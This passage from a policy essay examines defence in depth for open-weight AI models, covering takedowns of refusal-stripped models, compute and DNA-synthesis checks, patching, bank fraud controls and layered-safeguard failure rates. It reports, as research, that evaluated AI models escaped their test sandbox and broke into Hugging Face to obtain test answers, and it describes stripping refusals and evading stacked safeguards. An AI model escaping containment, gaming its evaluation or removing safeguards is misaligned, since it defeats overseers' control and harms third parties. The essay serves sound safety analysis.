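The usual objection to takedowns is that a skilled attacker doesn't need a host to supply a modified model, because they can legally download the original and cheaply remove its refusals themselves. No takedown policy will stop a state hacking unit or a competent criminal group.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted this point when he spoke to Transformer. But he distinguished between determined criminals removing safeguards for their own use and a platform distributing the altered models to everyone. He called Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, also called the altered models a problem, though his company sells protection against the attacks he warned about.

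Banned models can also reappear on other platforms. When the image-model platform Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, its users organized to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they were on Hugging Face. One of the five models with the hidden trojan was still available on another platform after Hugging Face had disabled it. A takedown by one host can therefore achieve very little if other hosts don't remove the model too.

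These examples all involve fairly small files, which are cheap to copy and store. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion weights, takes up roughly 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte per weight. Volunteers can still share a file that size, but few will do so for long unless a platform pays for storage and traffic. Takedowns should therefore work best for altered versions of the largest models, which are also the most dangerous.

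Nobody seems to have measured how much a takedown reduces use of a model. A host could help by publishing how often people downloaded a model before its removal and how soon copies reappeared. Until then, the case for takedowns depends on the reasonable assumption that some would-be misusers will give up if they can't find an altered model in a quick search. They are less skilled than those who would keep looking, so each can do less damage, but there are far more of them. Takedowns also do little harm to honest users, as long as hosts remove only models that people have altered or built for attacks.

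### Renting the machines

Few people own hardware that can run the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1.5 terabytes of weights, which take at least 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold, and its working data requires more. Most people who want to run their own copy will have to rent processors, so a computing provider could check who they are and refuse to serve known offenders.

How much a provider can see depends on what it sells. Partnership on AI observes that hosts running models on their own platforms can monitor use much as application developers can. Such a host receives every prompt, so it can filter requests and ban accounts. A company that rents out bare machines sees payments, running times and the volume of network traffic. To see more, it would have to inspect its customers' data, which hospitals and banks would not tolerate.

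Removing refusals wouldn't stand out on a rented machine either. Anthropic's edit to GLM-5.3 used about 2,200 hours of processor time, or about five days on 19 processors, and a provider could not tell that order from a law firm's fine-tuning job. Identity checks are therefore more promising here than monitoring. They can give investigators a name afterwards, though they won't reveal misuse as it happens. Some people won't commit a crime on a machine rented under their own name, but others will use a stolen identity or find a provider that doesn't check.

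Users can avoid these checks entirely by running smaller models at home. A model with 30 billion weights, such as Muse Glimmer, takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Compressed to half a byte per weight, which usually lowers its quality slightly, it takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. Compressed models are common. Faisal reports that 226,310 repositories on Hugging Face use a file format popular for running models at home, and that they hold 2.56 petabytes in total, an average of about 11 gigabytes each. Checks at computing providers thus apply mainly to the newest and largest models, and only until smaller ones catch up, which Epoch AI estimated in 2025 takes a year or less.

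### The remote-access chip rule

The US government already regulates some rented computing, but to enforce export controls rather than guardrails. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, brought in a rule on 19 November 2026 about remote access to advanced chips. Companies in China had been able to use chips they could not lawfully import by renting them in third countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using such arrangements to get around the existing restrictions.

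Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

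That is enough to train a substantial model and about 40 times what someone needs to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rule doesn't depend on what customers do with a model, and it doesn't cover criminals in Europe or the United States. It could affect misuse indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models, but it can't affect models that are already public. It also formally abolished a January 2025 export classification for AI model weights, but this didn't affect open-weight models because the classification had never applied to published weights.

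### The House chairmen's report

The day after the chip rule took effect, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes an investigation into where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them. The committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

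The chairmen mainly fear dependence. They compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap and worked well, but which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

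Misuse is a secondary theme for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which points to how cheaply people can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards. It also cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security that ran on a DeepSeek model. This incident is more serious than any publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by early October. Whether a host or computing provider could have intervened depends on where the attacker got the model and whose machines it ran on.

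The recommendation to share threat information and strengthen defences could help against attacks like this. The purchasing restrictions would not, because they wouldn't apply to criminals, who don't bid for federal contracts. An American alternative would not in itself reduce misuse either. If an American company released an open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, people could remove its refusals just as easily.

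## Barriers outside the model: biology, cyberattacks, fraud and abusive images

Someone with a private copy of a capable model, with its refusals removed, still has to act on its answers to cause harm. A would-be bioterrorist needs DNA and a laboratory, and a fraudster needs an account to receive the victim's money. Brooks relies on the companies that control these resources, whose checks still work after a model's weights are public. These checks are much more effective against some harms than others.

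### Biology: screening DNA orders

To build a virus from scratch, a person needs its genetic sequence, matching DNA, and the skill to turn that DNA into something infectious. Many sequences are public, and a model can help with planning, but laboratories usually buy their DNA from companies that make it to order.

Only about 200 makers of gene-length DNA exist worldwide, and about 70 per cent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute and its research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. An order for DNA includes the sequence, so a seller can infer more about the buyer's intent from it than from an order for pipettes, which reveals almost nothing.

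A supplier that screens its orders runs each sequence through software that looks for matches with dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and, if the software finds a match, whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA. The software is cheap, and some is free. Checking customers has cost more, because somebody had to look up their publications, employers and any sanctions against them. One study that IFP cites put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI.

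Even a small cost matters when screening is voluntary, because the supplier pays it and may lose impatient customers, while the public gets the benefit. Suppliers also see little risk, since no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Even so, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders at their own expense for nearly two decades.

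*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) describes the best-known published test of the voluntary screening system. With the knowledge of law enforcement, the researchers ordered fragments of a historic pandemic influenza virus and of the toxin ricin from 38 suppliers, using a pseudonym and the office address of an organisation with no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped fragments, and only one of them asked for evidence that a third party had authorized the work.

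The software may not have failed all 36 times, because the test couldn't distinguish a supplier that missed a match from one that noticed it and shipped anyway. Each fragment was legal and harmless by itself, and several consortium members told Edison and colleagues that they had noticed but would lose business if they held up legal orders. The orders also aren't recent. An account carried by UNMC, a medical university in Nebraska, places the screening practices in October 2023. But in a later round, eight American suppliers outside the consortium all shipped fragments that the researchers hadn't disguised. IFP says that unpublished studies, developed with help from industry and government, also found screening inadequate.

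AI can also make screening software less reliable. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025, found that freely available design programs could rewrite dangerous proteins so that screening tools no longer detected them reliably. This was a computer simulation, so it didn't establish that the redesigned proteins would work. The researchers then developed a patch that greatly improved detection. Developing the patch and distributing it to DNA companies took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. That is slow compared with the pace of model releases, but AI-assisted evasion is a secondary problem for now because, as IFP points out, nobody needs AI to get past a supplier that doesn't screen.

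### From voluntary to compulsory

On 5 November 2026 the White House required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers itself rather than rely on their assurances, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

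The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New ones may run only jobs that a verified screening program has approved.

These rules are much stronger than the voluntary system's, but they arrived late and leave a lot out. President Trump ordered the revision in May 2025 and allowed 90 days for it. The White House missed that deadline by 15 months, and the policy won't be in full force until October 2027. It doesn't bind companies, individuals or privately funded laboratories, so a supplier that sells only to them has little more reason to screen than before. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money.

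Biosecurity specialists pointed out other gaps in comments to *Science*, which 王 (2026) relays in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules do not cover the many synthesizers already in laboratories, and that researchers can alter DNA without synthesizing it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do the work in time.

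Congress could extend the duty to every supplier. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one such proposal in January, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a mandate, along with several DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies may be right, though a mandate is easy for them to support because the costs would fall on another industry.

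France offers some evidence that mandates work. After it publicized legal controls on certain DNA fragments in 2024, suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools they had earlier declined even when free. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, to keep access to the American market. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had upgraded its software because customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

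IFP argues that screening by DNA suppliers can help even if some suppliers don't do it. It bases this on a model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, that simulates a bad actor's repeated attempts to buy DNA. Raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieved almost nothing, but the benefit grew quickly once coverage passed 50 or 60 per cent. At 70 to 80 per cent, a substantial share of bad actors either gave up or got caught. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter for finding stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

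The comparison works only if a failed attempt is dangerous for the person who makes it. A supplier that declines an order without reporting it leaves the customer free to try elsewhere, so the duty to report suspicious orders may matter as much as the duty to screen them. The model also assumes that buyers can't tell who screens, and IFP warns against publishing lists. A certification scheme makes this hard to keep secret, because researchers have to know which suppliers they may use, and anyone else can then look for uncertified ones.

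### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone who obtains DNA still needs the skill to use it, and language models might teach some of that skill. The best evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices. All participants had internet access, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so that half had roughly what a person with an altered open-weight model would have.

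The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

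So the models didn't make novices competent at virology, but the trial can't rule out a meaningful effect. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results also suggested that the models helped somewhat. On growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis they added afterwards, pooling all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold gain.

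The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. The models often got sequences and reagents wrong, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy after watching it than after reading about it. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

The trial ran from June to August 2025. Its results are now too reassuring, because open-weight models outperform the closed models it used and novices have had another year to get better at using them. It was also too generous to novices in one respect, since it supplied the laboratory and materials that a real misuser would have to obtain. The trial didn't test people who already have the skill. If DNA suppliers don't check, a trained biologist with bad intentions would face little to stop them before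 the attack itself.

If prevention fails, public health services have to limit the damage. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers detection, attribution and response as well as prevention. Gronvall regards screening as one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

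### Cyberattacks: the time a patch takes

A program that exploits a software flaw works only on machines where the flaw hasn't been fixed. To fix it, the software's maker has to write an update, called a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. It also helps write patches, but a long list of flaws, such as the one Z.ai published with GLM-5.3, creates a lot of work for the software's maintainers, who are often a handful of volunteers.

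AI helps least with installing updates. A hospital may have to check that an update won't disrupt old equipment, and many small firms have nobody responsible for installing updates. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

Suppose a program runs on a million servers and each week half of the unpatched ones receive the patch. After four weeks, 62,500 are still vulnerable. By then attackers can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch, and an attacker with a capable model can check many servers without stopping. Patching therefore protects a well-run bank much better than a village clinic that installs the same patch later.

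Patches also don't protect against flaws that no defender has found yet. For those, an organisation relies on limiting what an intruder can reach and detecting intrusions quickly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both of these measures were relevant in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that earlier attackers had used AI for single tasks such as writing phishing emails, but this agent ran the whole intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion.

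Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading closed models, but their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Using its own machines also meant that it didn't have to send stolen credentials or the attacker's data to another firm.

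Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a group of its own models had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with their refusals reduced and its usual safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, inferred that Hugging Face might store the test answers, and broke in to get them. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker so it could write a patch, and gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders.

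The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng saw the episode as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, he contrasts it with some laboratories' account, in which open models enable attacks and well-guarded closed models protect against them. He would put less effort into making models safe and more into ensuring that people use them responsibly.

Ng is right about the defence, because an open-weight model did urgent work that the closed ones had refused. His contrast applies less well to the attack. The models that broke in weren't running with the guardrails that OpenAI puts on its public services, so the episode provides little evidence about whether those guardrails would have stopped them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model of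 their own ready before they need it.

Trusted access could solve part of the problem for closed models if defenders register before an attack. Hugging Face was admitted only afterwards, and many smaller organisations will never apply. Trusted access also does not help a company that is unwilling to send its logs elsewhere. Open-weight models strengthen the outer layer of defence against cyberattacks in a way that has no obvious counterpart in biology, where hardly anyone needs an unrestricted model at short notice to stop an outbreak.

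Fairly ordinary measures limit such an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating anything that runs code, giving each account as little access as possible and replacing credentials often. It concludes that the new element was the intruder's speed and autonomy. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

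### Fraud: the money has to go somewhere

A model can write a persuasive message in any language, and other AI systems can imitate a voice or a face. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. But the fraudsters still needed someone to make the payment and accounts to receive it, and banks control both steps.

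A bank's software scores each payment for signs of fraud, such as an unusual amount, a new recipient or an unfamiliar device. The bank can then delay the payment, refuse it or call the customer. British banks also compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. Criminals need accounts to move the money, so banks verify the identity of anyone who opens one. Companies can also require someone to confirm any large transfer by calling a known number, which protects against a fake video call however good the fake is.

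These controls stop a lot of fraud. According to the industry body UK Finance, British banks blocked £1.45 billion of unauthorized payments in 2024, about two-thirds of what criminals attempted, but criminals still took £722 million. They took another £451 million by persuading customers to send the money themselves, which is much harder to detect because the bank sees its real customer using their usual phone. These industry figures cover all fraud, whether or not it involved AI.

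Generative AI helps most with that second sort of deception, so the losses are likely to shift towards it. AI can also weaken the identity checks. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated documents and images to open accounts. Cryptocurrency payments can avoid banks altogether and are usually impossible to reverse.

Banks have a financial incentive to keep improving their fraud checks, while DNA suppliers have no comparable incentive. Banks often bear part of the loss, and since October 2024 British rules have required them to reimburse most people tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so a bank that lets a criminal open an account now pays part of it.

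### Abusive images: little left to control

Making a synthetic sexual image of a child requires little beyond a model and a home computer, with no ingredients to buy, accounts to open or targets to break into. Open image models became the usual tool for this soon after they appeared. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper relays an explanation from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. It says offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where others have little chance to moderate or detect what they make. Casper regards sexual deepfakes, including those of children, as one of the first areas in which AI is doing widespread and devastating harm.

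The foundation's analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Much of that increase must come from better video generators. The count leaves out anything the analysts didn't find, including material that offenders keep to themselves.

The law already forbids most of this. Britain has treated realistic fake photographs of child abuse much like real ones since the 1990s, and a bill its government introduced in February 2025 also made it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to produce them. American law has more exceptions. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban all computer-generated images that involve no real child, though obscene images and those of identifiable children can still be illegal. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images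 in his own home, while other charges went ahead. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal. Even where the law is clear, police can't enforce it until they learn that the images exist.

Online platforms mostly detect abuse images by reducing each picture to a short digital fingerprint and comparing it with a list of fingerprints from known images. This is fast and rarely wrong, but it misses newly generated images, which aren't on any list yet. Platforms can also use classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse. Classifiers make more mistakes, and neither method works on an encrypted conversation that the platform can't read. Once an analyst has identified a new image, its fingerprint goes on the list and platforms can block further copies. Detection can slow the spread of an image, which matters a great deal to a child whose face is in it, but only after the image has been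 made.

The same is true of sexual images of adults made without their consent. Since May 2026, American platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but everyone in a school may have seen the picture before it is removed.

Synthetic images can also take up investigators' time. Investigators have to work out whether each new picture shows a real child who needs rescuing, and realistic fakes make that slower.

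The outer layers have not contained this harm because most of them take effect too late and offenders can do so much without encountering any of them. Better safeguards in new models and takedowns by hosts do not affect the models that offenders have already downloaded.

### Where Brooks's claim is strongest

| Harm | What the misuser still needs | Who controls it | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
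| Biological attack | DNA, materials, a laboratory and skill | DNA suppliers and laboratories | Many suppliers have no duty to screen |
| Cyberattack | A reachable system with an open flaw | Software makers and whoever runs the system | Slow patching, and flaws nobody has found |
| Fraud | A victim and an account to receive the money | Banks, payment firms and employers | Customers who approve the payment themselves |
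| Abusive images | Nothing more to make them; an outlet to share them | Platforms and police | Private creation, and images on no list |

Brooks's claim holds up best for fraud. The barrier existed before generative AI, and the companies that run it lose money when it fails. A bank can block a payment without knowing whether the fraudster used a model, or which one. Stopping two-thirds of attempts is also worth a great deal when each successful fraud costs a limited sum.

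In principle, biology has the best barrier of the four, since an attacker needs both a physical product from one of a few hundred companies and a skill that most people lack. It could become Brooks's strongest example if governments required all suppliers to screen, and tested them. At present the test results are poor and the American rules are partial, and stopping two-thirds of attempts would not be enough in biology.

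How well barriers outside the model protect against cyberattacks depends on the target. Organisations that patch quickly and monitor their systems have a defence that open-weight models can improve. Those that can't do this get little protection, and they often include organisations such as hospitals, where an attack does the most damage to the public.

The claim is weakest for abusive images. This is a problem for Brooks's argument because they are the main misuse of the kind of model his employer, Black Forest Labs, makes. The company itself puts much of its effort into filtering and testing before release.

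## How the layers combine, and what defence in depth requires

Defence in depth means protecting something with several layers, arranged so that the failure of one doesn't defeat the whole. If a bank's fraud filter blocks two-thirds of attempts, for example, a third still get through, so the bank's other checks matter. The strength of the whole depends on how often each layer fails and on whether the layers fail together. When a developer publishes a model's weights, several layers fail at once.

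### Soldiers, reactors and Swiss cheese

An army that defends in depth holds several positions, one behind another, instead of a single strong line. Attackers may take the forward positions, but they lose soldiers and time, and the defenders use that time to bring up reserves. The German army fought this way on the Western Front from 1917.

Nuclear engineers borrowed the term but cared more about backup than delay. In a typical reactor, radioactive material would have to escape from the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the cooling circuit and the containment building to reach the public. The International Atomic Energy Agency also describes five levels of protection, which begin with preventing faults and end with emergency measures outside the plant if every earlier level fails to stop an accident.

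The usual picture of defence in depth comes from the British psychologist James Reason, and Dung and Mai (2025) summarize it in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese with holes where it can fail, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. In Reason's account, the holes also move because staff change, equipment wears out and managers cut corners.

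Computer security specialists also adopted defence in depth, and by about 2000 America's National Security Agency was recommending it by name. A company might combine passwords, firewalls and monitoring, so that an intruder who steals a password still has to avoid detection. Security specialists have a harder problem than nuclear engineers in one respect, because an intruder, unlike a faulty valve, looks for a way through the remaining barriers.

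People who misuse AI look for gaps in its safeguards. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* nevertheless recommends defence in depth for general-purpose AI, and expects it to include controls outside the model, such as restrictions on the materials an attacker needs.

### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose there are *k* layers, and layer *i* fails to stop a share *p*ᵢ of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, so that one layer's failure makes the next one's no more likely, the share that gets past all of them is

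*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Dung and Mai calculate that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion attempts, if their failures were independent. If they always failed on the same attempts, they would all fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

The next table uses invented failure rates to show how the calculation works for different users. The outside barrier could be a bank's payment check or a supplier's check on an order.

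| Who is trying | Refusals fail | Filter fails | Account ban fails | Outside barrier fails | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a closed service | 10% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Casual user of a released model, in an app with a filter | 10% | 5% | No ban | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Skilled user of a private copy | Removed | Removed | No ban | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The skilled user is a thousand times as likely to succeed as the user of the closed service, although both face the same outside barrier. To offset that difference by itself, the barrier would have to fail only once in 10,000 attempts.

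Casual misusers are much less likely to succeed than skilled ones, but only while they use the unaltered model. Suppose one casual misuser in five finds an altered copy online and runs it without a filter. Each of those people has a 1 in 10 chance of success, which raises the average for all casual misusers from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 49. If hosts took down enough altered copies that only one in ten found and ran one, the average would fall to about 1 in 96. On these figures, takedowns would prevent nearly half of the harm from casual misusers and none of the harm from skilled ones.

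People can also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The skilled user has a 65 per cent chance of success in ten tries, compared with about 1 per cent in a hundred tries on the closed service. After release, only the barrier outside the model can limit the number of tries, for instance when a bank closes a fraudster's account.

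Repeated attempts can also defeat safeguards on closed services. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each had a slightly less than 7 per cent chance of success. A safeguard can therefore stop 93 per cent of attempts and still give poor protection against someone who keeps trying.

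All of this assumes that nothing defeats several layers together. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators, because the same flood could reach them or their switchgear. Add to the example a 1 per cent chance of a shared cause that defeats all four layers, and the closed service's figure becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

That is about 1 in 100, a hundred times worse than before. Halving the filter's failure rate would now cut the total by only about 0.5 per cent, while halving the chance of the shared cause would cut it by almost half.

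When a single cause can defeat every layer at once, the risk from repeated attempts depends on the type of cause. If the cause has a separate 1 per cent chance of arising on each attempt, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 64 per cent. If 1 per cent is instead the chance that a method of defeating every layer exists at all, that figure is only about 2 per cent. But once somebody finds such a method, everyone they tell can use it.

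Releasing a model's weights is certain to make three of the four layers fail together against a skilled person with a private copy.

### Layers that fail together

Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. For two layers that face the same attempts, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

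Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same attempts. If each layer fails 10 per cent of the time, *P* is 1 per cent when *ρ* is 0, 5.5 per cent when *ρ* is 0.5 and 10 per cent when *ρ* is 1.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Of the 560 test actions that the safeguards should have blocked, two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent. Both judges missed the same 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Pairing a judge with a list of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, but the rules and a judge together missed only 1.3 per cent, about the rate expected if their errors were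 independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, *n* = ln *P* / ln *g*, where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own failure rates. By this measure, the two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge count as about 2. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Improving one layer did not always improve the combination. An extra set of rules cut the rule list's own misses by a fifth but added nothing to any group of three judges, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

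Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in Yang's test, so the rules and judges may not remain nearly independent against an attacker who knows the rules. The rules and judges overlapped more on another team's examples, most of which got past every layer.

Programmers ran into this problem decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which people separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. AI models can have even more in common than programmers do, and their errors tend to become more alike as the models become more capable.

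The invented figures for the closed service therefore probably overstate its protection if its filter is a version of the model it protects, as Anthropic's filters are. The results for Yang's two judges imply a correlation of about 0.43. With that correlation, the refusals and the filter in the example would both fail on 3.3 per cent of attempts instead of 0.5 per cent. The closed service would then let through about 1 attempt in 1,500, even without a cause that defeats all four layers.

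Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a larger combination of seven safeguards around an older open-weight model, attacking them separately and then together. Without any safeguards, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time. The strongest safeguard was a separate model trained to recognize harmful text, and they also tested the other six without it. The best of those six reduced the attack's success rate to 65 per cent by itself, and all six together reduced it to 57 per cent.

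Multiplying the six failure rates would have given a combined failure rate of about 14 per cent. That is far too low, partly because each rate already included the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times. A more careful estimate, based on which requests had beaten every safeguard in separate tests, gave 47 per cent, which was still too low. The safeguards' failures overlapped mostly because the model was more easily made to answer some requests than others, whichever safeguard was in place.

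The strongest safeguard let through 3 per cent alone, and all seven together let through 2 per cent, so the other six added very little. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a different kind of attack, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, the same safeguard let through 19 per cent. Using all seven safeguards also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 8 per cent, for the unprotected model, to 83 per cent. Few deployers would keep all seven running at that rate, and they would lose the protection of any they removed.

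Barriers outside the model can share causes of failure too. One convincing false identity might satisfy a cloud company, a DNA supplier and a bank. The released model can be another shared cause, because it can help the same person forge documents for the bank and disguise an order to the supplier. The 10 per cent assumed for the outside barrier in the example may therefore rise with each more capable release unless the people who run the barrier improve it.

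### Seven requirements for a released model

A developer or regulator who wants to rely on defence in depth for an open-weight model would need all of the following.

1. Some layers must still work when the user has the weights. In an estimate of skilled misuse, refusals and filters should have a failure rate of 100 per cent, which means they contribute nothing. Data filtering can contribute something against people who lack the missing knowledge. If it stopped half of the skilled users in the example, their 1 in 10 would become 1 in 20.

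2. The layers must fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai, who write about keeping AI systems themselves from causing harm, argue that researchers should often prefer a safeguard with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. They count cost as a weakness that many safeguards share. A company short of money may drop several expensive ones together, so layers under one management are less separate than they look.

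3. Each layer needs a named owner with the authority and money to run it. This includes the people who modify a model after release. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes through many hands, any one of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including a hidden backdoor.

4. Each serious harm needs its own layers. A bank's payment checks do nothing to stop someone who is growing a virus, so a developer can't add up safeguards across harms and call the total protection. The calculation has to be separate for each harm and for each kind of user. If only one layer remains in some case, its failure rate is the whole answer.

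5. Testers must measure the layers under attack, together, and with altered copies of the model as well as the original. The jump from 3 to 19 per cent in Alotaibi and Ahmed's work is a warning against relying on one kind of attack, and their six-layer result is a warning against testing each layer alone. Testers can check outside barriers as well, as Edison and colleagues did with DNA suppliers.

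6. Someone must collect reports of incidents and near misses. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and after release nobody sees most of the attempts. Özcan and colleagues want national systems that record and classify AI incidents early enough to give warning. The most useful reports would identify the model, state whether anyone had altered it, and list which layers failed and which one finally worked. With enough of them, analysts could begin to estimate how often layers fail together.

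7. The outer layers must be working before the dangerous capability spreads. A screening rule that takes effect a year after the release leaves a year in which the developer's estimate was wrong.

### Adaptation buffers

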